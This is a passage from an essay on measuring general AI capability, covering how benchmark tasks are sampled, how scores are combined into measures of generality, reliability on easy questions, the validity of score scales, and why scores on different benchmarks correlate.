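Adding more questions to each task also can't replace adding more tasks. Dhar and colleagues separate the error from asking a limited number of questions per task from the error from sampling a limited number of tasks. But in their final formula, the total error shrinks with the number of tasks multiplied by the number of questions per task. That can't be right in general, because we could then learn the average over all tasks from a single task with enough questions.

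The guarantee also requires that the test tasks be drawn from Q at random and independently of one another. The developers must not have used these tasks to improve the system, and users' later tasks must also come from Q.

A sample of tasks supports a weaker guarantee when developers see the tasks first. Suppose a company builds 1,000 versions of a model, tries them all on the same 50 random tasks and releases the best. A guarantee for the released version has to hold for all 1,000 versions at once, which widens the margin from ±0.19 to about ±0.33. If the company trains directly on the tasks, the number of versions it is in effect choosing among has no useful limit, so the simple bound no longer applies.

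Dhar and colleagues illustrate their view with engineers who design robots to play sports. One engineer prepares a robot for handball and badminton only, and it fails at polo. Another optimises for all three and succeeds. But the successful engineer knew that the robot would have to play polo, so the example illustrates coverage of known tasks. It doesn't show how a robot would do at a sport that neither engineer had thought of. The sampling argument can extend to unforeseen sports only if they were in the population from which the test was drawn.

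### Where the tasks came from

Among the well-known suites, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), one of the oldest, comes closest to these conditions. The team wanted varied, interesting tasks created by an independent party, so that researchers' own preferences would not shape them. They chose games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. From the 381 listed on Wikipedia, they selected 123, keeping games that had their own Wikipedia page and a single-player mode, leaving out prototypes and games with adult themes, and checking that each one ran on their software. They then drew 50 at random as test games.

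They adjusted their methods on five other games, and recommended that researchers ideally run a finished method on the test games only once. This separation was useful because one method, which tried to identify objects on the screen, did reasonably well on those five games but much worse on the test games. The agents still practised each test game for 5,000 rounds before the scored rounds began, so the suite sampled a method's ability to learn Atari games that its designers had not used to adjust it.

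Later researchers were less careful. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) report that some teams chose their settings using the entire suite, and others chose different settings for each game. They warn that methods could come to fit the particular games in the standard suite, which by then had only 60. They consider entirely new problems the ideal test of generality, but impractical, and ask researchers to return to using different games for practice and testing.

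The tasks in most suites for language models were not drawn at random. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled nine English tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reused existing datasets that researchers in the field already regarded as "challenging and interesting", and included tasks with little training data so that a model would need to reuse what it had learned elsewhere. Even if they had drawn the nine tasks at random from all language tasks, Hoeffding's margin would be ±0.45.

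Within about a year, models had scored 88.4 on GLUE, above its estimate of human performance, 87.1. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with a harder suite, *SuperGLUE*, and described in detail how they chose its tasks. They asked language researchers for proposals and received about 30. They required automatic scoring, existing public training data and a suitable licence, and preferred simple formats. They then tried the remaining candidates on people and on BERT, a leading language model of the time, and rejected tasks that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for the model, which left eight. These rules are sensible for a competition, but they select for tasks that researchers find interesting, that a computer can mark and that current models fail.

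*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) covers far more subjects. Its suite, MMLU, has 57 tasks, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice questions for medical licensing and graduate admissions exams. The team made every question multiple choice because written answers are hard to grade. They described the result as a measure of "arbitrary real-world" text understanding. It would be more exact to say that MMLU samples the subjects people take exams in, and only the parts of each subject that can be tested with four-option questions.

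The 57 tasks aren't independent draws either. Some cover the same subject at different levels, such as high school psychology and professional psychology, so a model's score on one is a good predictor of its score on the other. A suite with many near-duplicates behaves like a smaller suite, so Hoeffding's margin for 57 independent tasks, ±0.18, is too narrow for it.

BIG-bench, which followed in 2022, let a much larger group choose the tasks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), 450 authors at 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks, from biology problems to tests of social bias. The choice therefore depended less on one team's taste, although the contributors still largely came from the AI and software communities. Researchers then often used a much smaller subset, BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the filters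 that produced it. Its makers excluded tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human scores, and kept only those with multiple-choice or exact-match answers. They also dropped every task on which the best model had beaten the average human rater, leaving 23.

Newer models soon scored above 90 percent on those 23 tasks, and developers stopped reporting the scores. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) replaced the tasks with harder ones meant to preserve and widen the range of skills tested.

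Choosing tasks that models currently fail makes the first scores misleadingly low. A model that gets 30 percent on BIG-Bench Hard may do much better on ordinary language tasks, because the suite excludes tasks that models were already good at. Sceptics who cite low scores on a new suite as evidence of narrowness are therefore relying on a biased sample. Once the suite is popular, developers work on its tasks, and scores can become misleadingly high. Some of the rise may reflect real improvement across the whole population of tasks, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone. Contamination of the training data adds to the uncertainty.

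### Gato

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's Gato, a single neural network, on 604 tasks, one of the longest task lists of its time. The tasks included playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. They converted words, images, button presses and joint movements into one kind of sequence, and trained the network to predict the next word or action. Gato used the same 1.2 billion adjustable numbers for every task, whereas AlphaZero needed a separately trained network for each game.

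Gato got over half of the expert score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random play counts as zero. The experts were other AI systems, mostly trained for a single task each, and Gato learned by imitating recordings of them. DeepMind started each control task by showing Gato part of a successful demonstration.

These 604 tasks came from Gato's own training, so the result is closer to a census than to a sample. It describes those tasks quite well, but the sampling argument doesn't justify extending it to others. The tasks are also less varied than their number suggests, since 254 of them come from DM Lab, a single collection of simulated 3D environments. Reed and colleagues said their strategy was to keep broadening the training data "towards covering any task, behavior and embodiment of interest", though they also hoped that the resulting agent could learn further tasks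 from little extra data.

They tested that hope by keeping four tasks out of training. Gato could not fit a long enough demonstration into its memory to learn a new task on the spot, so they trained it further on a limited number of examples. They used a smaller version of the network and compared different kinds of earlier training:

- On balancing a pole on a cart, and on an assembly task for a simulated robot, earlier training on all the data worked best.
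- On a DM Lab task about collecting apples, earlier training on other DM Lab tasks was already enough to approach the maximum score, and adding the rest brought no visible gain.
- On the Atari game of boxing, a network with no earlier training seemed to do better than any of the others.

Reed and colleagues suggest that boxing looked too different from the rest of the training data. Gato did better in a separate experiment with a real robot arm. In training, it had only seen the arm put a red block on a blue one. After further training, mainly on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60 percent of the time, whereas a system trained from scratch on the blue-on-green demonstrations succeeded 0.5 percent of the time. DeepMind had also added some simulated demonstrations to Gato's further training, so earlier learning may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is so large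 that it probably helped.

Gato transferred some of what it had learned, mostly to tasks that resembled the old ones. The block-stacking result is better evidence of this than its performance on the 604 training tasks. But four held-out tasks and one variation on block stacking, all chosen by the researchers, are far too few to estimate how often Gato's earlier training would help it with a new task.

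### The museum of everything

Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can capture the full complexity of the world, and that adding more categories does not help. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a children's book about Grover, a character from *Sesame Street*. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms are an odd assortment, including one for carrots and one for things that can tickle you. At the end, Grover opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

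"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" objects to how benchmark makers choose tasks, arguing that a real test of progress towards general abilities would use tasks selected systematically or from a theory of those abilities. GLUE tests only English and leaves out most of what linguists study about how context affects meaning. ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that its creators presented as covering the world of objects, took 45 percent of its images from the United States and about 1 percent each from China and India. A collection built from Hindi searches would contain very different pictures of weddings and spices. Companies repeat the claims of generality in their publicity, as Microsoft did in 2021 when it described beating the human score on SuperGLUE as "an important milestone toward general AI".

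The best reply to the museum argument is that a sample need not be complete. An opinion poll leaves out nearly everyone and can still be accurate, because the pollster has defined a population and drawn from it by a known method. The Atari team did much the same. Their 50 games can represent the 123 games on the final list, though not everything, and readers can object specifically to Wikipedia's choice of famous games if they think it distorts the result. A hospital could list last year's requests to its staff, draw 500 at random, keep them from the developers and run a finished system on them once. The average score would be accurate to about ±0.06 for requests of that kind, as long as next year's resemble last year's.

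This reply defeats the argument from incompleteness, but the complaint about arbitrary choice still holds. The reply also leads to roughly what Raji and colleagues recommend, which is to use benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and to study broader abilities by other means, such as analysing a system's errors. They go too far in suggesting that being finite is itself the problem. However large ImageNet was, its shortage of pictures from India would be a defect in a sample of the world's images, and a much smaller random sample could avoid it.

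Sampling still can't support a claim about all tasks, because nobody has a list of all tasks to draw from. Legg and Hutter's set E is at least exactly defined, but sampling from it requires a weighting, and the weighting depends on the reference machine. Researchers can also write a program that generates new tasks, so that developers can't see them in advance, but the sample then represents only the kinds of task the program can produce.

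## Combining scores: averages, uneven profiles and measures of generality

Evaluators usually want to combine a system's task scores into a single number. Suppose system A scores 80 out of 100 on each of five tasks, while system B scores 100 on four of them and 0 on the fifth. Both average 80, so a leaderboard that showed only averages would rank them equally, even though B can't do one of the tasks at all.

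Other ways of combining the same scores separate the two systems:

| Rule | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the five scores and divide by five | 80 | 80 |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the five scores and take the fifth root | 80 | 0 |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 80 | 0 |

### What each rule assumes

In an arithmetic mean, each point gained on one task offsets a point lost on another. The mean suits someone whose next task is equally likely to be any of the five, because the expected score is then 80 with either system. Dhar and colleagues apply the same rule when they define generality as expected performance on a randomly drawn task.

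The geometric mean suits a job that needs all five abilities. If each score is the percentage chance of getting one step right, and the steps succeed or fail independently, A completes a five-step job with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, and B never completes it. The geometric mean therefore ranks systems in order of their chance of finishing such a job.

The minimum score is the strictest measure. By this measure, a system is only as general as its weakest ability, so improving any other ability does not raise its score.

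Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these rules as points on one scale. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

M(p) = [(s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean when p is −1. As p falls toward negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The lower p is, the less a strength can offset a weakness. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential area, so a measure of it should use values of p below 1.

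That is a reasonable reading of "general", but the best rule for combining scores depends on how the result will be used. A firm that knows B fails the fifth task can give that task to a person and get perfect results on the other four, which A can't provide.

Under the strict rules, a small change in a score near zero can also change the result greatly. If B scored 1 instead of 0 on the fifth task, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 40, and on a test of 100 questions one lucky guess could make that difference. The result also depends on how examiners group the tasks. If they merged B's last two tasks into one category with a score of 50, B's geometric mean would rise to 84 and overtake A's, although neither system had changed.

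### Separating capability from generality

In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure of generality that doesn't require sorting tasks into subjects. It uses how a system's success falls as tasks get harder. Any system with limited resources will fail when tasks get hard enough, so they took generality to mean solving all the tasks up to some level of difficulty.

Let ψ(h) be the proportion of tasks of difficulty h that a system gets right. The measure then has four parts:

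- Capability is the area under this curve, Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.
- The average difficulty of the tasks the system solves is H = (1/Ψ) ∫ h ψ(h) dh.
- Spread is S = √[Ψ(2H − Ψ)].
- Generality is 1/S.

A perfect generalist solves every task up to difficulty Ψ and none beyond it. The average difficulty of the tasks it solves is half of Ψ, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. If a system with the same capability fails some easy tasks and solves some harder ones instead, that average rises and generality falls.

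For a small example, let difficulty run from 0 to 10 and take three systems with the same capability:

| What the system solves | Ψ | H | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task up to difficulty 5, and none above | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Every task above difficulty 5, and none below | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 |

On a test with the same number of tasks at each difficulty level, all three systems would average 50 percent. The researchers also rescaled generality to run from −1 to 1, which gives the three systems scores of 1, 0 and −1. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder would have a capability of only 2 but perfect generality, so it would be a reliable assistant for simple jobs.

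Capability and generality also separate in real test-takers. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed the results of 48 people and 12 computer systems on a test of continuing letter sequences. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people, because they solved some difficult sequences whose patterns suited them and missed easy ones with a different kind of pattern. Among 496 people who solved mazes, capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03), and about 13 percent did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. The correlation was higher among the people who took the letter test, at 0.36. It reached 0.92 in a comparison of people, monkeys and neural networks at recognising objects, although the researchers suspected that the experiment's design had inflated it.

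Whether the measure rates system A as more general than system B depends on which questions A gets wrong, and a table of averages by subject doesn't show this. Suppose each of the five tasks includes questions of every difficulty. B gets 80 percent right at every level, since it fails only the fifth task. If A misses the hardest fifth of the questions in each task, it is a perfect generalist and beats B. But if A's mistakes fall at random on easy and hard questions, its curve is identical to B's.

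Measures of generality also depend on how difficulty is defined. When the researchers compared 419 programs for classifying iris flowers, the most general program under one measure of difficulty was not the most general under another. The choice matters a great deal for language models, which can win olympiad medals and still miscount the cups in a photograph. This is a serious lack of generality if difficulty is defined by what people find hard. If it is defined by what other language models find hard, the same results might show performance declining steadily as tasks get harder.

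### A score based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, the October 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, takes its categories from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on a century of research into which test scores rise and fall together. The proposal defines AGI as matching or exceeding the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult, divides this ability into ten areas, and gives each area 10 points. Raji and colleagues had asked for tasks selected from a theory, and the proposal goes at least partway by basing its categories on one.

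| Area | Example of what it tests | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list of nonsense words | 2 | 4 |
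| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting, comparing, copying | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Researchers call such a profile "jagged". GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for remembering anything new from one day to the next. Both models also got 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations, which are made-up claims stated with confidence. Newer models have replaced both, so these totals don't describe today's most capable models.

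The framework specifies tasks and leaves graders to choose the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good score on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for passing a task. This makes the overall score harder to train for than a fixed benchmark, but it also means two graders can reach different totals for the same model.

They also warn that a system's strengths can hide its weaknesses. A model that can't store memories can keep an enormous amount of text in its context window, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can search the web. They say these "capability contortions" create a brittle illusion of generality. That seems too harsh as a general rule, since people with poor memories keep notebooks and we still consider them competent. Their better argument is that when a job depends on weeks of accumulated experience, keeping it all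 in context takes a lot of computation and eventually fails. Examiners can test this by setting such a job.

#### Equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable and that the total "could be misleading". They give the example of a system that scores 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. That comparison supports a combined score closer to the minimum than to the arithmetic mean they use.

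Reynolds (2025) makes the same point in *From Checklists to Clusters*. A system that scores 90 percent for speed and zero for memory storage gets 9 points from those two areas, the same as a system that is mediocre at both. Reynolds also objects that examiners test each system only once.

The weights also give only 11 of 100 points to the parts of the framework that most directly test whether a system can learn new things. Memory storage is worth 10 points, and adaptation, in which the system must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, is worth 1. GPT-5 got zero for both. A system could fail both and still score 89, even though the capacity to acquire abilities is what many people mean by general intelligence.

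Fourati recalculated the scores using stricter rules, which gave GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58, a geometric mean of 16 and a harmonic mean of 0. GPT-4 scored 27 on the arithmetic mean and 0 on the other two. Fourati then averaged the results over all values of p from −1 (the harmonic mean) to 1 (the arithmetic mean), which gave 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends heavily on how zeros are handled. Its zero for memory storage should make the mean exactly 0, but Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number to avoid this. With a floor of one percent of full marks, the mean would be about 39. Nothing about GPT-5 determines which floor is right. The averaged score of 24 also depends on the floor, as well as on the range chosen for p.

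Fourati supports the new measure by noting that 24 and 7 are closer than the arithmetic means to the two models' scores on certain hard reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 had scored between 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 about 6 percent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence because it covers only two models, each on a different test, and a harder or easier test would have produced different percentages. Fourati's appeal to psychology is not decisive either. Human abilities do tend to correlate, but psychologists have long let strengths offset weaknesses by adding up scores on different tasks in classical IQ tests.

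#### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues avoid averaging by using percentile levels, which in effect set a pass mark for each task and require a system to pass most of them. If the pass mark is 75, A passes all five tasks and B passes four, so both qualify. If it is 85, A passes none and B still passes four. The rule can therefore favour B despite its blank on the fifth task, and it gives no credit for scores just below the pass mark.

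Their separate requirement that a general system be able to learn new skills partly corrects for this, because it works like a minimum score for one especially important ability. This is a sensible compromise, and Hendrycks and colleagues could adopt something similar by capping the total score of any system that scores zero for memory storage.

#### Whose abilities?

Changing the list of areas can matter even more than changing the weights. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten areas to a psychologist's list of 16 broad human abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs.

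*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but reaches a very different score. It marks a system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each domain, averages the cognitive domains, and gives that average half the total weight, with the other half for sensory and motor ability. A disembodied program with perfect marks in every cognitive domain would score 0.5.

The categories in any list of human abilities come from how people differ from one another, and machine abilities may not divide along the same lines. Almost every adult who can do calculus can also count the cups on a table, so human tests have little reason to check both. Speed is an especially poor category for machines, because a company can roughly halve a model's response time by running it on more hardware.

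The human list still suits the question Hendrycks and colleagues asked, which was how close a system comes to a well-educated adult. It is also useful in practice, since employers have designed most jobs around people. But it is a poor basis for saying that machines have uneven abilities and people do not. In an August 2026 essay on measuring AI capability, the researcher Gregory Lewis imagines a bat scientist who reports that humans have astonishing vision but atrocious biosonar.

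### The floor of performance

Reynolds's complaint about testing systems only once applies to most benchmarks. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer easy questions correctly again and again. In one question, models see a neon sign and have to name the colour of the third letter of each word.

The Google team wrote 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The team compared several ways of scoring. The usual one is the percentage of correct answers on a single try. A much stricter one gives credit for a family only if a model gets all four questions right in all four attempts at each, which takes 16 correct answers.

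On a single try, the top five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly, but they averaged 86 percent under the strict rule. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8 percent to 92.4 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent under the strict rule, and the weakest model scored 18.6 percent.

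Some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right 16 times. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been scattered at random, with a 97.8 percent chance of success on each answer, it would have got all 16 right about 70 percent of the time. Its actual figure was much higher, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. Yet each of the top five models solved every family at least once. For these models, then, the floor consists largely of kinds of question that they can answer, but not reliably.

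Many of those questions involve pictures. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers. Faisal attributes 31 percent to misjudging positions, directions or paths, and 23 percent to miscounting objects. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. Reliability is therefore uneven too, and a single reliability score would hide this just as a single average does.

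These results cover the easy end of the difficulty curve, which most benchmarks leave out. Benchmark makers usually drop easy questions because every good model gets them right, at least on one try, so they don't help to rank models. But on the measure by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, failures on easy questions distinguish a specialist from a generalist of equal capability. These failures also matter to anyone who wants to automate a process, because a model that does a simple step correctly in a demonstration may sometimes get it wrong when it has to repeat it many times.

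The exam can't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. Like BIG-Bench Hard, the exam therefore over-represents known weaknesses. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. The team kept questions that at least three of four human raters answered correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8 percent on one attempt, below the best models. A person with that accuracy who made errors at random would get 16 answers right in a row only about a fifth of the time. People may do better if their mistakes also cluster, or if they can check their work.

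### Why the steps on a scale are not equal

All these methods treat scores as quantities to add, multiply or compare in size. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability justifies this. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30, but nobody has shown that moving from 10 to 20 percent on a benchmark represents the same gain in ability as moving from 20 to 30 percent.

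Lewis grants that benchmark scores are proper quantities in themselves. Someone who gets six sums right out of ten has solved 50 percent more than someone who gets four. But this doesn't show that the first person is 50 percent better at mathematics. That conclusion depends on how closely the test result tracks the trait being tested, and how closely that trait tracks the ability people care about. Even if both relationships are loose, the scores can show that one person is probably better than another. Showing how much better would require both relationships to be almost as exact as a law of physics.

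More sophisticated scales run into the same trouble:

- Chess ratings translate into odds of winning, which are real quantities, but a program that beats another at coding contests by odds of 1,000 to 1 isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at coding.
- A model's accuracy at predicting the next word is exact too, much as reaction time is in people, yet someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as clever.
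- On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the size of each step depends on the shape of the curve that its makers assume between ability and score.

Lewis's longest discussion is of time horizons, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses to track progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If every minute represented the same amount of capability, that update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd and suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so steady gains in ability would look like exponential growth in minutes. If ability itself were growing exponentially,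 Lewis argues, we would also have to place a mathematics PhD many orders of magnitude above a child who knows the times tables.

Even the simple comparison between A and B assumes that each point on the test represents the same amount of ability. Both have an arithmetic mean of 80. But if the last few points are the hardest to earn, and true ability is the score squared, divided by 100, then A has 64 on every task while B still averages 80. If ability is instead ten times the square root of the score, A averages 89 and B 80. Both conversions leave 0 and 100 unchanged and keep every score in the same order, but which system has the higher average depends on the conversion used.

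The capability measure by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues has the same weakness, since stretching part of the difficulty scale changes the area under the curve. But stretching the scale doesn't change whether a system is a perfect generalist, because such a system still solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it.

Lewis has some hope that measurement will improve. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand unevenly, but physicists eventually developed a theory that defined the scale. AI researchers have no comparable theory yet. In the meantime, Lewis recommends asking narrower questions and considers economic measures perhaps the least bad summary, because people already care about wages and unemployment.

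Some uses of averages remain valid despite this argument. If every task is pass or fail, the percentage passed is a count, and a random sample of tasks can estimate what proportion of a defined population of tasks a system can do. Comparisons area by area also remain valid. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' areas, so its total would be at least as high under any choice of weights and any rescaling that preserves order. But its total of 57, against GPT-4's 27, does not show that it is twice as intelligent.

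## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 in all ten areas used by Hendrycks and colleagues. More generally, a language model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at programming and science questions too. Many people conclude that one general ability explains all the scores, which is step 4 of the argument from many tasks. People's test scores also rise together, and psychologists have disputed the same inference about them for more than a century.

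### Correlation and the general factor

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores follow each other. If students who do well in French tend to do well in mathematics, the correlation between the two subjects is positive. It is 1 if the scores, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, and about 0 if students' French marks don't help predict their mathematics marks. A rank correlation uses only the order of the test-takers, so it avoids Lewis's objection that the steps on a test may not be equal.

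In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests correlated positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. They also cite studies that found a similar pattern in orangutans, dogs and deer. Spearman proposed that a single hidden quantity, which he called g (for general intelligence), contributes to performance on every test.

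Researchers often look for such a quantity with principal component analysis (PCA). On a graph with one axis for each of two tests and a dot for each test-taker, correlated scores form a long, thin cloud that runs from bottom left to top right. The first principal component is the line along the length of the cloud, the direction in which the test-takers differ most. More tests add more axes, but the idea is the same. A test-taker's position along the line is a weighted sum of all their scores. The larger the share of the scores' total variance, or spread, that lies along the line, the better this one number could replace the whole set.

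If K tests all correlate with one another at r, and the researcher first puts them on a common scale, the first component's share is

[1 + (K − 1) × r] / K

In principal component analysis (PCA), if ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.45, the first component accounts for 51 percent of the variance in scores, close to the 40 to 50 percent that Ilić and Gignac report for people. With K tests, this share can't fall below 1/K, so 25 percent on four tests would mean no correlation at all. Factor analysis, a related method, sets aside the part of each score that is specific to one test and models only what the tests share, so its percentages aren't strictly comparable with those from PCA.

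Neither method can identify what makes the scores correlate. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity that would cause the pattern. Researchers have replicated the pattern many times but still disagree about whether the capacity exists.

How strongly scores correlate also depends on who takes the tests. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) recounts how Spearman split one set of test-takers by ability. The average correlation between tests was 0.78 in the low-ability group and 0.47 in the normal group. A different group of language models could likewise have a smaller general factor than today's models do.

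### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No language model has been tested on every benchmark. Old models were never run on the newest tests, and developers stop reporting results on old tests once every good model scores near 100 percent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compare models that have no test in common. The team came from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

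They assume that each model has one level of capability, each benchmark has one level of difficulty, and the score depends on the gap between them:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- C_m is the capability of model m.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale as capability.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores climb as capability rises.
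- σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula gives scores of 23 percent for GPT-4 and 88 percent for GPT-5. The curve flattens at both ends because all very weak models score about 0 percent and all very strong ones score about 100 percent.

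Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if each shares a benchmark with a third model. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. They set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language benchmark.

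The method would assign every model a capability score even if models had many unrelated abilities, so the index alone isn't evidence of a single ability. Ho and colleagues also say that one number can't fully describe a model. The relevant evidence is how well the method's predictions fit. On average, they accounted for 81 percent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 percent on those with more than 25.

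Some of the gaps between actual and predicted scores follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The index also depends on how researchers divide up the tests. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the results without adding new information.

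### How strong the pattern is

Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks drawn from a set of 17. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test would. Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models.

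Other researchers have measured the first component or factor directly. Ilić and Gignac downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a public leaderboard run by the firm Artificial Analysis. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a later and larger set of benchmarks from the same leaderboard. Krakauer collected scores mainly from developers' own reports. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated the missing scores from those of similar models.

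| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Share of variance on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | About 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | PCA | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | PCA | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Not stated | 2023 or later | PCA | About half |

The 66 percent is Krakauer's figure for Ilić and Gignac's study. Zhu gives that study's average correlation as 0.73, which would mean a first principal component explained at least 75 percent of the variance, so some of the differences in the table come from the choice of method. The five results are also not fully independent, because two of the studies drew on the same leaderboard. Even so, every study found one dimension much larger than the rest.

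#### How many dimensions

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used similar methods in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* but found three factors instead of one. They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and interpreted the factors as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. These accounted for 33, 31 and 17 percent of the variance. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, so a general factor could sit above all three, as g sits above narrower abilities in theories of human intelligence. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that, with so few models, the three-factor description fitted the data rather poorly.

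*BenchMIRT* (2026), a study by the non-profit research institute Ai2, used results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks to estimate how hard each question was and which abilities helped a model answer it. The analysis produced two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, although Ai2 had not specified which benchmarks were meant to measure which. Researchers usually class BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety benchmark, but it tracked general reasoning, with a correlation of 0.85. One BBQ question involves a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber, and a model that loses track of who is who can get it wrong without being prejudiced.

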